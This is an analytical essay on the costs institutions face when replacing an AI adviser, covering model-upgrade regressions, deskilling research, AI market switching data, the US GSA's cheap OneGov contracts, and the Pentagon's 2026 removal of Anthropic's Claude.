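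A ministry that has spent months checking one model's work can't assume that the results apply to the next. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) shows why this is true even when the next model has a better average score. Xu and Wu asked each of a series of OpenAI models, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same 900 test questions 50 times. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the repetition let them separate real changes from luck.

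In every comparison, some questions got reliably better answers and others got reliably worse ones. Even where the overall score rose, by as much as 7.3 percentage points, the answers to up to 8.3% of the questions got worse. If the same rate applied to the minister's forty parliamentary answers, which it may not, an upgrade could make about three of them worse while improving the set as a whole. The ministry could find out which ones only by testing the upgrade on its own work.

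Those models all came from one company. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) swapped models from different companies inside the same AI agent and measured how often the agent still complied after being put under pressure. The rate differed by 3.3 percentage points between one pair of models and by 2.5 between another, with no clear difference between the third pair. These shifts are small, given rates above 93%, but a bank or a defence ministry would still have to run the test to know that.

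Skipping the tests saves work, but failures can then go unnoticed. In 8% of the genuine changes that Kim's assistants checked by hand, the withdrawn model had failed without any visible error. One dog-breed identification app had started to answer "Golden Retriever" every time, because its code turned the missing model's error into a fixed reply. Software that advises a minister could fail in the same way, producing plausible but worthless output that only somebody who knew the subject would notice was wrong.

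Replacing an AI adviser also requires getting the new one approved, however good it is. Taboga points out that banks, hospitals, law firms and public administrations need documented data handling, a way to audit the system, control over the country where data is stored, and a company they can hold liable. A rival with an equally good model may not yet have any of these agreements in place. Most of the approval work is specific to one provider, so it has to be repeated for a new one, and faster programming doesn't shorten the wait for a security review. The Pentagon's removal of Claude depended partly on estimates of how long recertification would take.

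### Habits

Staff who use a model every day learn things about it that nobody writes down. They may know, for example, that it compares budgets well but makes mistakes in footnotes, so they check the footnotes. With a new model, they don't know where to look, so for a while they check too much or too little. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which examines the users who protested when OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, suggests that practices developed around one model may not carry over to another that does the same job. It also cites research on an AI companion that shut down, which found that some users experienced the loss as something like a death. Budget analysts are unlikely to feel that way about a spreadsheet assistant, but they may still have to relearn how to work with its replacement.

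Habits also make people stop checking. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, uses game theory to show how sensible individual choices can lock in a whole group. Each person saves time by accepting the system's output without verifying it, and each person's lapse does little harm. When everybody does it, the shared standard of accuracy falls, and no individual can restore it alone. The argument is purely theoretical, but it suggests that a leader who wants the office to stay able to work without AI would need a verification rule that everybody follows, because even conscientious hires have the same incentive to stop checking.

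### People who can no longer do the work

An AI adviser is hardest to replace when the institution wants people to take the work back, whether permanently or only while it changes providers. Suppose a minister has 400 spending requests, and each takes a trained analyst three hours to read. That is 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks for one person. Ten analysts could finish in three weeks, but if only two remain, they would need 15. Hiring solves this shortage if trained people are available. The problem is harder if the remaining analysts have also lost some of their skill.

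The best-known evidence that this can happen comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four clinics in Poland that had introduced an AI system to help doctors find growths in the bowel. The doctors then used the system for only some examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

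Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without AI. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They had also kept practising without AI some of the time, which staff in an office that uses AI for everything would not do.

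The weak point is the comparison over time. Something else may have changed in those months, such as the mix of patients or the number of examinations each doctor had to do. The researchers adjusted for differences they could measure, but they did not randomly decide which doctors would be exposed to AI. They also don't report whether the doctors' performance would have recovered after a few weeks without the system. Recovery time matters most for switching costs, because losing a skill does little harm if it returns within two weeks.

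In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin, working at Anthropic, asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. They randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without help. Those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, against 67% for the others, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

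Because the researchers assigned the assistant at random, this is stronger evidence of causation than the Polish comparison, although it covers a single short session and a small group. People who asked the assistant to explain ideas did much better on the quiz than those who let it write the code. An office could in principle adopt AI and keep training its juniors if it made them ask for explanations, but this is slower, and a manager with a tight deadline might not insist on it.

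Both results are weak evidence about policy advice. Spotting a growth on a screen is a visual skill with a clear right answer, and a quiz can test knowledge of a programming library an hour later. A policy analyst has to judge which of several uncertain forecasts deserves attention, knows the people who produced them, and may wait years to find out whether she was right. Her skill might last longer than a doctor's ability to spot growths, because it draws on general knowledge that she uses all day. It might also decay unnoticed, because she has no equivalent of a detection rate to track. The two studies make it reasonable to expect some loss of skill where people stop doing a task, but they give no basis for estimating its size in a ministry.

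### How often customers actually move

Customers appear to switch AI models often, which they would not do if replacing one were as hard as the list suggests. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) analysed usage on Microsoft's cloud service Azure and on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers one connection to hundreds of models. On OpenRouter, the most popular model usually kept its position for only a few months. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most used models in December had existed in February.

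Competition has also spread usage across more companies. Du (2026) reports in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the usual index of market concentration, which is 10,000 for a monopoly, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years. This is equivalent to a change from about two equal-sized firms to nearly five. Taboga also mentions a start-up, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. In the formula, Lindy's g was large enough to cover any plausible S.

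A new model can reach the top of the rankings without drawing customers away from other providers. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell almost exactly as fast as use of the new model grew, while use of rival companies' models barely changed. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a huge share within a week, but use of the other leading models continued as before. New models mostly replaced older ones from the same company or attracted work that nobody had given to a model before. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* describes it as surprising that older models often kept their users on OpenRouter, where changing models is so easy. Two of the three possible reasons it gives are switching costs: trying out a new model may be more burdensome than it seems, and customers may have built their applications around the old one. The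 third is that the old model may simply suit some tasks better.

On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still put over 90% of their usage through a single model, and Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation with the others. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure at that time came from OpenAI, so a firm could use several models without dealing with a second provider. An earlier analysis, *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), found that applications on OpenRouter, which offered models from rival companies, commonly used several models at once.

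Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI carried 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 and only 23% in July, and reads the fall as a sign that customers' loyalty is not permanent. Yet the four companies' own traffic nearly tripled over the same period, from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week (a token is a word or part of a word), while all other traffic grew from 2.9 trillion to 44.8 trillion. If most new work went to cheaper models, the share could have fallen this far without any customer moving existing work. The figures are therefore stronger evidence that an institution choosing its first AI adviser has alternatives than that an institution can easily leave the adviser it already uses.

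OpenRouter's customers are also an unusual group. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) puts the service at just under 1% of the market for running AI models. Its main attraction is easy switching between models, so switching should be at least as easy for its customers as for anyone else.

Kim's data offer a sharper test, because users of a withdrawn model have to move to another one. They must check the new model whichever provider they choose, so switching providers takes less extra effort than at any other time. Among the changes with a named destination, only 8% went to a different provider, 16% added a second provider alongside the first, and around 70% stayed with the same provider. Developers whose software had broken were no more likely to leave than the rest. Lock-in would produce this pattern, but so would customer satisfaction, and the code isn't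 enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Which costs are falling

Connecting a model to other software is getting easier, and this will probably continue. Aggregators such as OpenRouter let a customer send the same request to a different company's model, and can do so automatically when the first one fails. Taboga counts the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools and data, among the things a customer has to set up. But a rival model can use many of the same links, so the customer mainly has to redo the passwords and access rules. Only 3% of Kim's cases involved software that already routed its requests through a layer that could reach several models, and those developers were just as late as the others.

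AI also makes it cheaper to rewrite whatever the standards don't cover. Of the changes that Kim collected, 43% list an AI coding assistant as a co-author. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, describes coding agents that can write a program, test it and correct their own errors, and expects them to help firms build some of the software they now buy. A ministry could ask a new provider's agent to rebuild the connections that tied it to the old provider. But Klotz cautions that writing software makes up less of its lifetime cost than running and maintaining it, which commonly cited estimates put at 60% to 80%. Vendors also use the same tools to add personalisation and link their products more tightly to customers' workflows, which makes leaving harder.

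An AI adviser is also easier to replace when it has rivals of similar quality. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model ranked third on a widely used index of model ability, roughly level with one of Anthropic's leading models, and cost 35% less to run through the index's tests. An institution that loses access to its provider now has several capable models to turn to. But because these models are similar in quality, it gains little by switching while its current provider behaves well, so it has little reason to practise switching.

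Prompts are partly portable. How much a prompt depends on a particular model is hard to predict, but models can help rewrite it, and institutions can quickly check the new version against saved test questions. Existing methods could make memory portable, but whether that happens depends mostly on what providers allow and what institutions store themselves.

Automated tests are getting cheaper to run, but someone who understands the work still has to decide what counts as a good answer. Security reviews take as long as the reviewers need. Human skill is the only item on the list that becomes harder to replace the longer the AI system works well, because in the meantime nobody practises the work or trains juniors.

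An institution's total switching cost can therefore rise even as most of its components fall. In Kim's figures, moving a simple application took 6 lines of code, while moving one with document retrieval took 155. If an office starts with a chatbot, then connects it to the archive, then lets it draft the answers and stops hiring people to do so, its switching cost rises faster than better tools can reduce it.

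## How do cheap first contracts lead to dependence?

When customers find it hard to leave a provider, the provider can charge them more later, so it may sell them the first contract at a loss. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, call this pattern "invest then harvest" and credit it to a 1988 paper by the economists Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro.

Suppose an AI adviser costs any provider $10 million a year to supply, and a ministry needs one for two years. Switching providers after the first year would cost the ministry $6 million. Rivals cannot charge less than $10 million for the second year without losing money, so the first provider can charge up to $16 million before the ministry would save money by switching. But if several providers foresee that extra $6 million, they will compete for the first contract, and the winner may have to cut its first-year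 price to $4 million. The ministry then pays $20 million over the two years, the same as if switching were free.

The table below varies these invented figures. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Cost of leaving that providers expect | Actual cost of leaving | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
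| 15 | 15 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

A ministry that keeps its own records and trained staff can leave more cheaply than providers expect, so it comes out $4 million ahead. A ministry that would find leaving very expensive loses $5 million. Providers expect to collect an extra $15 million from it later, but they can discount the first contract by only $10 million because the price can't fall below zero. Free training or support would narrow the gap. The ministry also loses if only one provider bids, since that provider doesn't need to give up its later profit.

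A low first price also limits the loss if the adviser turns out to be useless, because the ministry has wasted $4 million instead of $10 million. However, the minister who signs the first contract may announce a saving and retire before the second contract, leaving a successor to deal with the higher price.

### One dollar per agency

The US government has recently tried something close to this. In April 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, launched OneGov to negotiate one set of terms for the whole government. That August, GSA announced that any federal agency could buy a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, for $1. Anthropic matched the offer with Claude. Google then charged 47 cents for Gemini, and Elon Musk's xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months of its Grok models. FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy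 won quick raves from federal IT leaders* described the companies as undercutting one another, which the theory predicts when several sellers want the same customer.

Reports differ on the price of Anthropic's GSA deal. *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Washington Technology, 2025) puts it at $1 per agency, while *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) puts it at $1 per user.

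By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for the programme's AI products, and about 3.4 million people had access to them, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. In September, GSA put the number at roughly 3.5 million federal employees. These figures measure access, not how many people had come to rely on the tools.

### The argument over "buying-in"

In a March 2026 paper, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, treated the OneGov prices as loss leaders, which are products sold below cost to bring customers in. She argued that agencies face the larger costs after signing, once staff have built the tool into their routines and the agency has let its own capacity to do the work decline. She doubts that the deals tie agencies to one product technically and thinks habit matters more. At a webinar reported by FedScoop, she said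 she would "weep" if told to destroy the Claude account that holds her projects.

Her paper draws on the section on "buying-in" in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchases. A company buys in when it offers a price below its expected costs and plans to recover the loss later, through contract changes or overpriced follow-on contracts. The regulation doesn't forbid low offers, but it makes contracting officers responsible for preventing the recovery, for example by getting the seller to commit to later prices at the start. A one-year contract for $1 with no price for the second year lacks that protection. But a low price alone doesn't establish buying-in, because the company must also expect to overcharge later.

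To restore the missing protection, Tillipman proposes that vendors commit in advance to the price after the promotion and publish the terms for the whole life of a deal as a condition of joining OneGov. Agencies would limit the scope of their trials and track how dependent they were becoming. They would also secure exit rights in the first contract, while they could still walk away, because she argues that their current leverage will not last past renewal.

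Mike Horton, the acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation until November 2025, told FedScoop that the vendors wanted him to build his department's workflows around their products, so that he would still be stuck with them when the price went from $1 a year to "a million dollars a minute". Ask Sage, a company that helps organisations use AI products, filed formal protests against the OpenAI and Anthropic deals in August 2025, claiming among other things that they bypassed competition. Ask Sage had its own interest in the matter, since a firm that has to cover its costs can't match a price of $1.

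When the first renewal was announced, Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, explained that agencies "wanted the ability to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy acquisition." She also argues that agencies lose bargaining power when each negotiates alone. Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, has pointed out that an agency paying full price for its licences would still have had to pay for integration and maintenance.

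These are good reasons for a cheap trial, but agencies could have experimented just as freely if they had known the later price. GSA couldn't fix the total bill in advance because nobody knew in 2025 how much agencies would use the tools. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, expected vendors to work out their renewal prices from usage during the trial. But GSA could still have asked for a minimum discount.

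### What agencies pay now

The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offers were all due to end on 30 September 2026. On 10 September, GSA announced a 27-month agreement with OpenAI that starts on 1 October. Agencies pay for the tokens they use at a 50% discount, with no platform fee and no minimum spend. OpenAI also waived a monthly licence fee of $15 per user, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*.

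Anthropic first extended its old offer by a month. Then, on 27 October, GSA announced a 40% discount on Claude, again with payment by use and no minimum purchase, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Google has twice extended its Gemini offer at the original price of 47 cents per agency, now until 28 February 2027, according to Will (2026) in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

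An agency whose usage would cost $1 million a year at the normal rate therefore pays OpenAI $500,000 or Anthropic $600,000, instead of the roughly one dollar that either company used to charge. Anthropic estimates that its new agreement could save the government $1 billion, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. If Anthropic measured that saving against its normal prices, government customers would pay $1.5 billion after the 40% discount.

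Paying by use also makes the bill harder to predict. Wilkinson cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that vendors don't make clear how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost.

A price rise after a trial is weak evidence of harvesting, because no company was going to supply its product for $1 forever. GSA also began charging for a service of its own, USAi, a platform where agencies can experiment with AI. It was free until September 2026, and agencies now pay a platform fee plus usage charges. MeriTalk's *GSA Begins Charging Agencies for USAi* notes that GSA had already announced its plan to recover costs in a budget document.

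Harvesting means charging locked-in customers more than a competitive price. By that standard, the new terms look mild. The discounts are open to agencies that never took the first offer, so dependent agencies get the same terms as newcomers. Competition for newcomers therefore helps protect both. Both companies also charge less than their normal rates, although a buyer as large as the US government would expect that. Felipe Millon, who runs OpenAI's government sales, told FedScoop months earlier that the largest agencies would probably get better prices than a commercial customer because of their size.

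Gemini's price allows a more direct test. An agency that spends $500,000 a year on ChatGPT could use Gemini for 47 cents until the end of February. If it stays with ChatGPT, it may think ChatGPT is worth the extra money, or it may expect switching to cost more than a few months of savings. The number of agencies that switch would therefore be more informative than the size of the discounts, especially if the others were asked why they stayed. The renewal announcements don't include that number. Anthropic says, according to MeriTalk, that weekly users of Claude for Government have increased about eightfold since February, but both satisfied and trapped customers would add to that total.

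The OpenAI agreement also leaves room for later price increases. GSA describes the pricing as stable, but its announcement specifies a discount of half off the list price, so agencies would pay more if the list price rose. Because there is no minimum spend, an agency can stop paying at any time, but it would still have to find another way to do the work. By the end of 2028, ChatGPT may be connected to far more of an agency's files and procedures than it is today, so any harvesting is more likely at the next renewal than under the current agreement. Google is also adding to what agencies might have to replace. In October 2026, while its 47-cent offer was still running, it introduced AI agents for government services (Will, 2026, *Google launches Gemini for government services as new ‘agentic solution’*).

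The renewals support at least one of Tillipman's proposals. In August 2026, a month before the offers were due to expire, a distributor stated on its website that ChatGPT's price would depend on the number of users. OpenAI then dropped the user fee and charged for usage. An agency that had budgeted from the published information would have planned for per-user pricing instead of usage charges.

### The health department's stopgap

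The Department of Health and Human Services gave all its staff access to Claude in December 2025, after the $1 offer. In October 2026, with the offer about to end and no replacement announced, it said it would give Anthropic a new contract without inviting other bidders. According to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, the department argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summarising and data analysis. Several companies sell products that do these things, but only Anthropic could provide what the department was really asking for, "continuity of the existing Claude deployment".

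Tillipman read this as an admission of dependence. When the department explained that the contract was a six-month bridge to a competitive purchase, she asked why it hadn't prepared for an end date that everyone knew about.

The same department had recently managed without Claude, though. Earlier in 2026, President Trump banned Anthropic's tools across the government, and the department disabled them. A federal judge has since blocked the ban. David Timm, a lawyer who handles government contract disputes, said in FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions* that the department had been "able to muddle through", presumably with other models. The department's Food and Drug Administration began moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Gemini.

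The department evidently could manage a switch when the president left it no choice, but it preferred to avoid one when it was free to decide. The bridge contract may also have been small. According to FedScoop, the simplified procedure the department used applies only to contracts below $350,000, though Timm said it was unclear whether this was the right procedure because the department's notice gave no price. The episode seems to reflect habit and late planning more than a provider's power to set its price. GSA announced the new Claude terms four days before the old offer ended, so the gap the department had worried about closed anyway.

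### Mainframes and office software

Federal agencies faced this problem long before they bought AI. In a 1993 study of their mainframe purchases, the economist Shane Greenstein found that an agency was likely to buy from a company whose machines it already had, even after he allowed for other reasons the company might suit it. Software written for one make of mainframe often wouldn't run on another, so agencies had a strong technical reason to stay with the same company. AI models are easier to replace in this respect because they all accept instructions in ordinary language.

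In a later case, according to *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* (Bright, Emeny and colleagues, 2026), the Department of Agriculture paid $112 million more for Microsoft Office than it would have paid for Google Workspace, because it expected switching to cost even more. The paper cites as its source a 2021 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The department's expectation could have been wrong. Officials who like their present software have little reason to keep such an estimate low, and nobody learns the true cost of switching unless the department switches.

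The Department of Transportation has since chosen Google Workspace under a five-year contract worth $89 million. The first users moved in about 22 days, according to GSA figures that FedScoop reported in early 2026, and the department expected the other 50,000 employees to follow that year. Executives at Google and its distributor said savings from OneGov had made the contract possible. A cheap first contract can therefore help a customer pay to leave one supplier, even if it makes the customer dependent on the next.

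### Faults that the vendor leaves unfixed

A vendor can also take advantage of a dependent customer without raising the price, by spending less on fixing faults. Burnat and Davidson analyse this with a mathematical model. For example, a benefits office might use an AI adviser that sometimes misreads the rules on who qualifies for help. The vendor decides how much to spend on preventing such errors, and the office decides how closely to watch for them. Monitoring takes money and effort, so the office does more of it when it can use the findings, for instance to win compensation or believably threaten to leave.

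High switching costs weaken the office's threat to change vendors, so evidence of bad advice becomes less useful and the office monitors less. Fewer errors then come to light, so the regulator is less likely to penalize the vendor, and the vendor spends less on preventing them. The vendor still supplies all the safety documents that the purchasing rules require, because it would lose the sale without them, so the paperwork can look as good as ever while the advice gets worse.

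Burnat and Davidson illustrate the effect with a product that would cause harm 60% of the time if the vendor did nothing. If the office has evidence of harm, it can recover 1/(1 + *s*) of its loss, where *s* is the switching cost. The chance of obtaining evidence is 1 − exp(−(*t* + *m*)), where *t* is how open the vendor is to inspection and *m* is how much the office monitors. The vendor is only as open as the purchasing rules require, so *t* = 0.2 in this example.

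| Switching cost *s* | Share of loss the office can recover | Monitoring *m* | Chance of evidence | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 0.03 | 21% | 37% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.10 | 26% | 27% |

In the model, cutting the switching cost from 9 to 1 more than triples monitoring and lowers the chance of harm by about a quarter. Independent audits reduce the chance of harm even more. If the regulator finds evidence often enough without help from the vendor or the office, the vendor prevents all the harm, however high the switching cost. An auditor who only checks the vendor's documents would have very little effect.

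Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from real contracts. Their model also has only one vendor, so it leaves out competition for new customers. That competition probably pushes vendors to fix widespread faults, which would lose them sales elsewhere. It would do less to get an error in one state's eligibility rules fixed, because hardly any other customer would notice it.

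## What happened when the Pentagon dropped Claude?

On 27 February 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave his department six months to stop using Claude. On 5 October, 220 days after the order, the department announced that it had stopped. Other companies' AI models had taken over the work. This is the most complete known case of a government dropping an AI adviser. It tests both the claim that an institution can't do without such a system and the claim that it can drop one just by changing a setting.

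### How Claude entered classified work

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the lawsuits that followed Hegseth's order, sets out the undisputed history. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance. In July 2025, the Pentagon's chief AI office signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

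In early March 2026, Anthropic was still the only AI company with models on the department's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Rivals had good models to sell, but none was running on those systems yet.

Much of that work went through the Maven Smart System, a platform operated by the data company Palantir on which the military organises its intelligence. According to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, analysts used Maven to find and sort satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials also used the technology to write one-page briefs that went up the chain of command, so what a commander read could depend on what Claude had picked out.

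Claude had no control over weapons. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the department used it more like a chatbot than an agent that carries out tasks by itself. It ran on top of existing software and appeared only in certain places. Removing it should therefore have been easier than removing a system that ran equipment.

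Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the US military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day in the war against Iran, with AI doing analysis that used to take days. His figure covers the whole campaign and doesn't isolate Claude's share, but it suggests that the department could not simply have handed the work back to human analysts.

### The two restrictions

In autumn 2025, the department and Anthropic began discussing a further use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to AI models. Anthropic's terms for the department already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on use and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but refused to drop two, on the mass surveillance of Americans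 and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, an under secretary and the department's technology chief. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written to address some of what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not reliable enough for uses where a mistake could kill people. Amodei presented both points as knowledge of how the model fails, and denied second-guessing how the military conducts operations. He repeatedly offered to help the department move off Claude if it preferred another vendor.

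The department replied that the uses Anthropic feared were already prohibited, so further promises were unnecessary and the software should be available for every lawful purpose. It also objected to giving a company any say. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives on 24 February that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later argued in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

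If the law already forbids everything in the two restrictions, neither the department nor Anthropic had much at stake in whether the contract included them. The disagreement makes more sense if it was about unclear cases. An officer unsure whether a search of phone records amounts to mass surveillance would normally ask a military lawyer. Under Anthropic's terms, the officer would also have to consider a contract with a supplier.

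Neither side complained about the quality of Claude's advice. At the February meeting, Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities", then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department or anyone affiliated with the department. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Rita Lin, the judge who wrote the California ruling, pointed out that the first threat implied the company was a danger and the second implied it was essential. Both threats make sense if the department wanted to keep Claude and change the terms.

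### The order and the 180-day memo

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, adding "We don't need it, we don't want it". Hegseth gave his own department six months to stop using it and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The next day, the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

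On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. In a memo dated 6 March, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told commanders to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days. CBS News, which obtained the memo, reported that the affected systems included those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products on Pentagon work.

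Davies alone could grant exemptions. She would consider them only for critical activities where "no viable alternative exists", and the applicant had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. The department thus allowed that it might not be able to replace Claude everywhere, even while it called Claude an unacceptable danger. The number of exemptions she granted would measure the department's dependence better than any official's general description of the changeover.

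| Date in 2026 | Days since the order | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Trump and Hegseth order the government to stop using Claude |
| 6 March | 7 | Davies's memo allows 180 days |
| 27 August | 181 | Hegseth's six months end, and a California judge rules for Anthropic |
| 2 September | 187 | The memo's 180 days end |
| 10 September | 195 | Michael puts the changeover at about 90% |
| 25 September | 210 | An appeals court in Washington rules for the department |
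| 5 October | 220 | The department announces that it no longer uses Anthropic's products |

### Forecasts of how long it would take

Michael expected minimal disruption. Another early estimate was three months or more. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, gave the longest forecast in a Reuters report that Military Times carried in March. He said certifying a replacement system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months.

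The forecasts differ so much partly because they refer to different tasks. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a new model was simple, which may well be true. The new model still has to pass security reviews, and someone has to rebuild whatever staff and contractors had built around the old one. Kahn described software changes at the Pentagon as "excruciating" and said even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

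The changeover took just over seven months, which was longer than Hegseth allowed and much shorter than Saunders feared. The department may have hurried its reviews, or the new models may have run on platforms that it had already certified. Saunders may also have been right about particular systems, since a department can stop using one product before its replacement is approved everywhere.

### Work during the changeover

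People inside the department described more than "minimal disruption" to Reuters in March. Staff were doing some of Claude's tasks, such as searching large datasets, by hand with tools like Microsoft Excel. Programmers had lost Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, and faced losing the agents they had made to sift through data. Palantir had used Claude Code to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows, so it would have to rebuild parts of Maven as well as replace the model.

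Many of them didn't want to switch. One contractor said career IT staff hated the order because they had only just got military users comfortable with AI. An official said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Others complied slowly. Some kept using Claude to build new automated workflows, which would have added to the work of leaving. Others prepared to go back to Claude because they expected Anthropic and the government to settle.

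Contractors had to choose between moving quickly to a rival and withdrawing from Claude in a way that would let them return. The second option makes sense if the ban might end next month, but contractors who choose it spend time preserving the old system instead of learning the new one.

Most of these people spoke anonymously, and those who dislike an order are more likely to complain about it to a reporter. Still, several described changes in their own daily work. One senior official who reported the programmers' frustration also thought they should not have relied on a single tool.

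Kahn also worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. No public account measures how often this happened.

By June, more than three months after the order, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The department kept using Claude in operations against Iran, which one expert told Reuters was the clearest sign of how highly it valued the tool. It could also have kept Claude out of caution, because changing software during a war is risky even when the replacement is just as good.

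### Conflicting accounts of when Claude left

On 10 September, Michael told reporters that the changeover on classified systems was about 90% complete and would finish by the end of the month. He said the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

But several people familiar with the matter, including former defence officials and contractors, told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in the week before the 5 October announcement. They said Claude was part of Maven and was helping with research, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. The department issued its statement in response to the BBC's questions about these interviews.

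The accounts are partly compatible, because if a tenth of the work had yet to move on 10 September, some people would still have been using Claude later that month. Michael didn't explain what the 90% referred to. It could have been systems, users or tasks, and the remaining 10% could have included some of the most important work.

The accounts of Maven are harder to reconcile. Michael may have meant only Maven's main functions, and some users may have kept a connection to Claude that he didn't count. The BBC's sources may have combined what they knew about Maven from earlier in the year with Claude's continued use elsewhere. Both sides also had reasons to slant their accounts. Michael had led the failed negotiations and wanted the changeover to look smooth, and some contractors wanted Claude back. There is good evidence that the department used Claude until about the end of September, but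 it remains uncertain when Claude left Maven.

Even the end date is a little uncertain. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* also quotes a department spokesperson as saying that the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". On 20 November, a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered, "Not for sort of war activities", then excluded supply chain work and the tasks that Anthropic refuses, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A plain "no" would have matched the October statement better. He may have been speaking loosely or leaving room for a remaining use, such as work with Mythos, an Anthropic model especially good at finding software vulnerabilities. In May, he had described Mythos as a separate matter for the whole government.

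### The replacements

OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. Scientific American reported that OpenAI accepted the department's demand for unrestricted use, then hurriedly added limits on surveillance after a backlash from its staff and the public. If those limits held, the department dropped Claude over Anthropic's conditions and then accepted a similar condition from OpenAI.

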